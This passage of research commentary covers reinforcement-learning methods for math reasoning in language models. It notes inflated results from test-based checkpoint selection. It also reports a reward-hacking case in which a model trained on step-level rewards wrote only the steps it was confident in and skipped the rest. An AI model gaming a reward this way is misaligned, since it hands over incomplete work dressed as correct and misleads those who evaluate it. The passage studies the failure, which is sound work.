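On the 90 AIME questions, the gains over GRPO are about three questions for Nemotron and one for Qwen. Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its test scores, which tends to inflate all the results. They also replaced each wrong answer that earned a positive advantage with one of its correct continuations, so the gains don't come from the new rewards alone. Sampling the continuations roughly doubled the computation needed to generate answers.

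Rewards for individual steps can introduce new faults. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first detected error, the model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and skip the rest. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a step-scoring model to choose which answers to train on, keeping 4 from a pool of up to 16. As the pool grew and the selection became stricter, accuracy rose and then fell. It began to fall at a larger pool size when the scores affected only which correct answers were kept.
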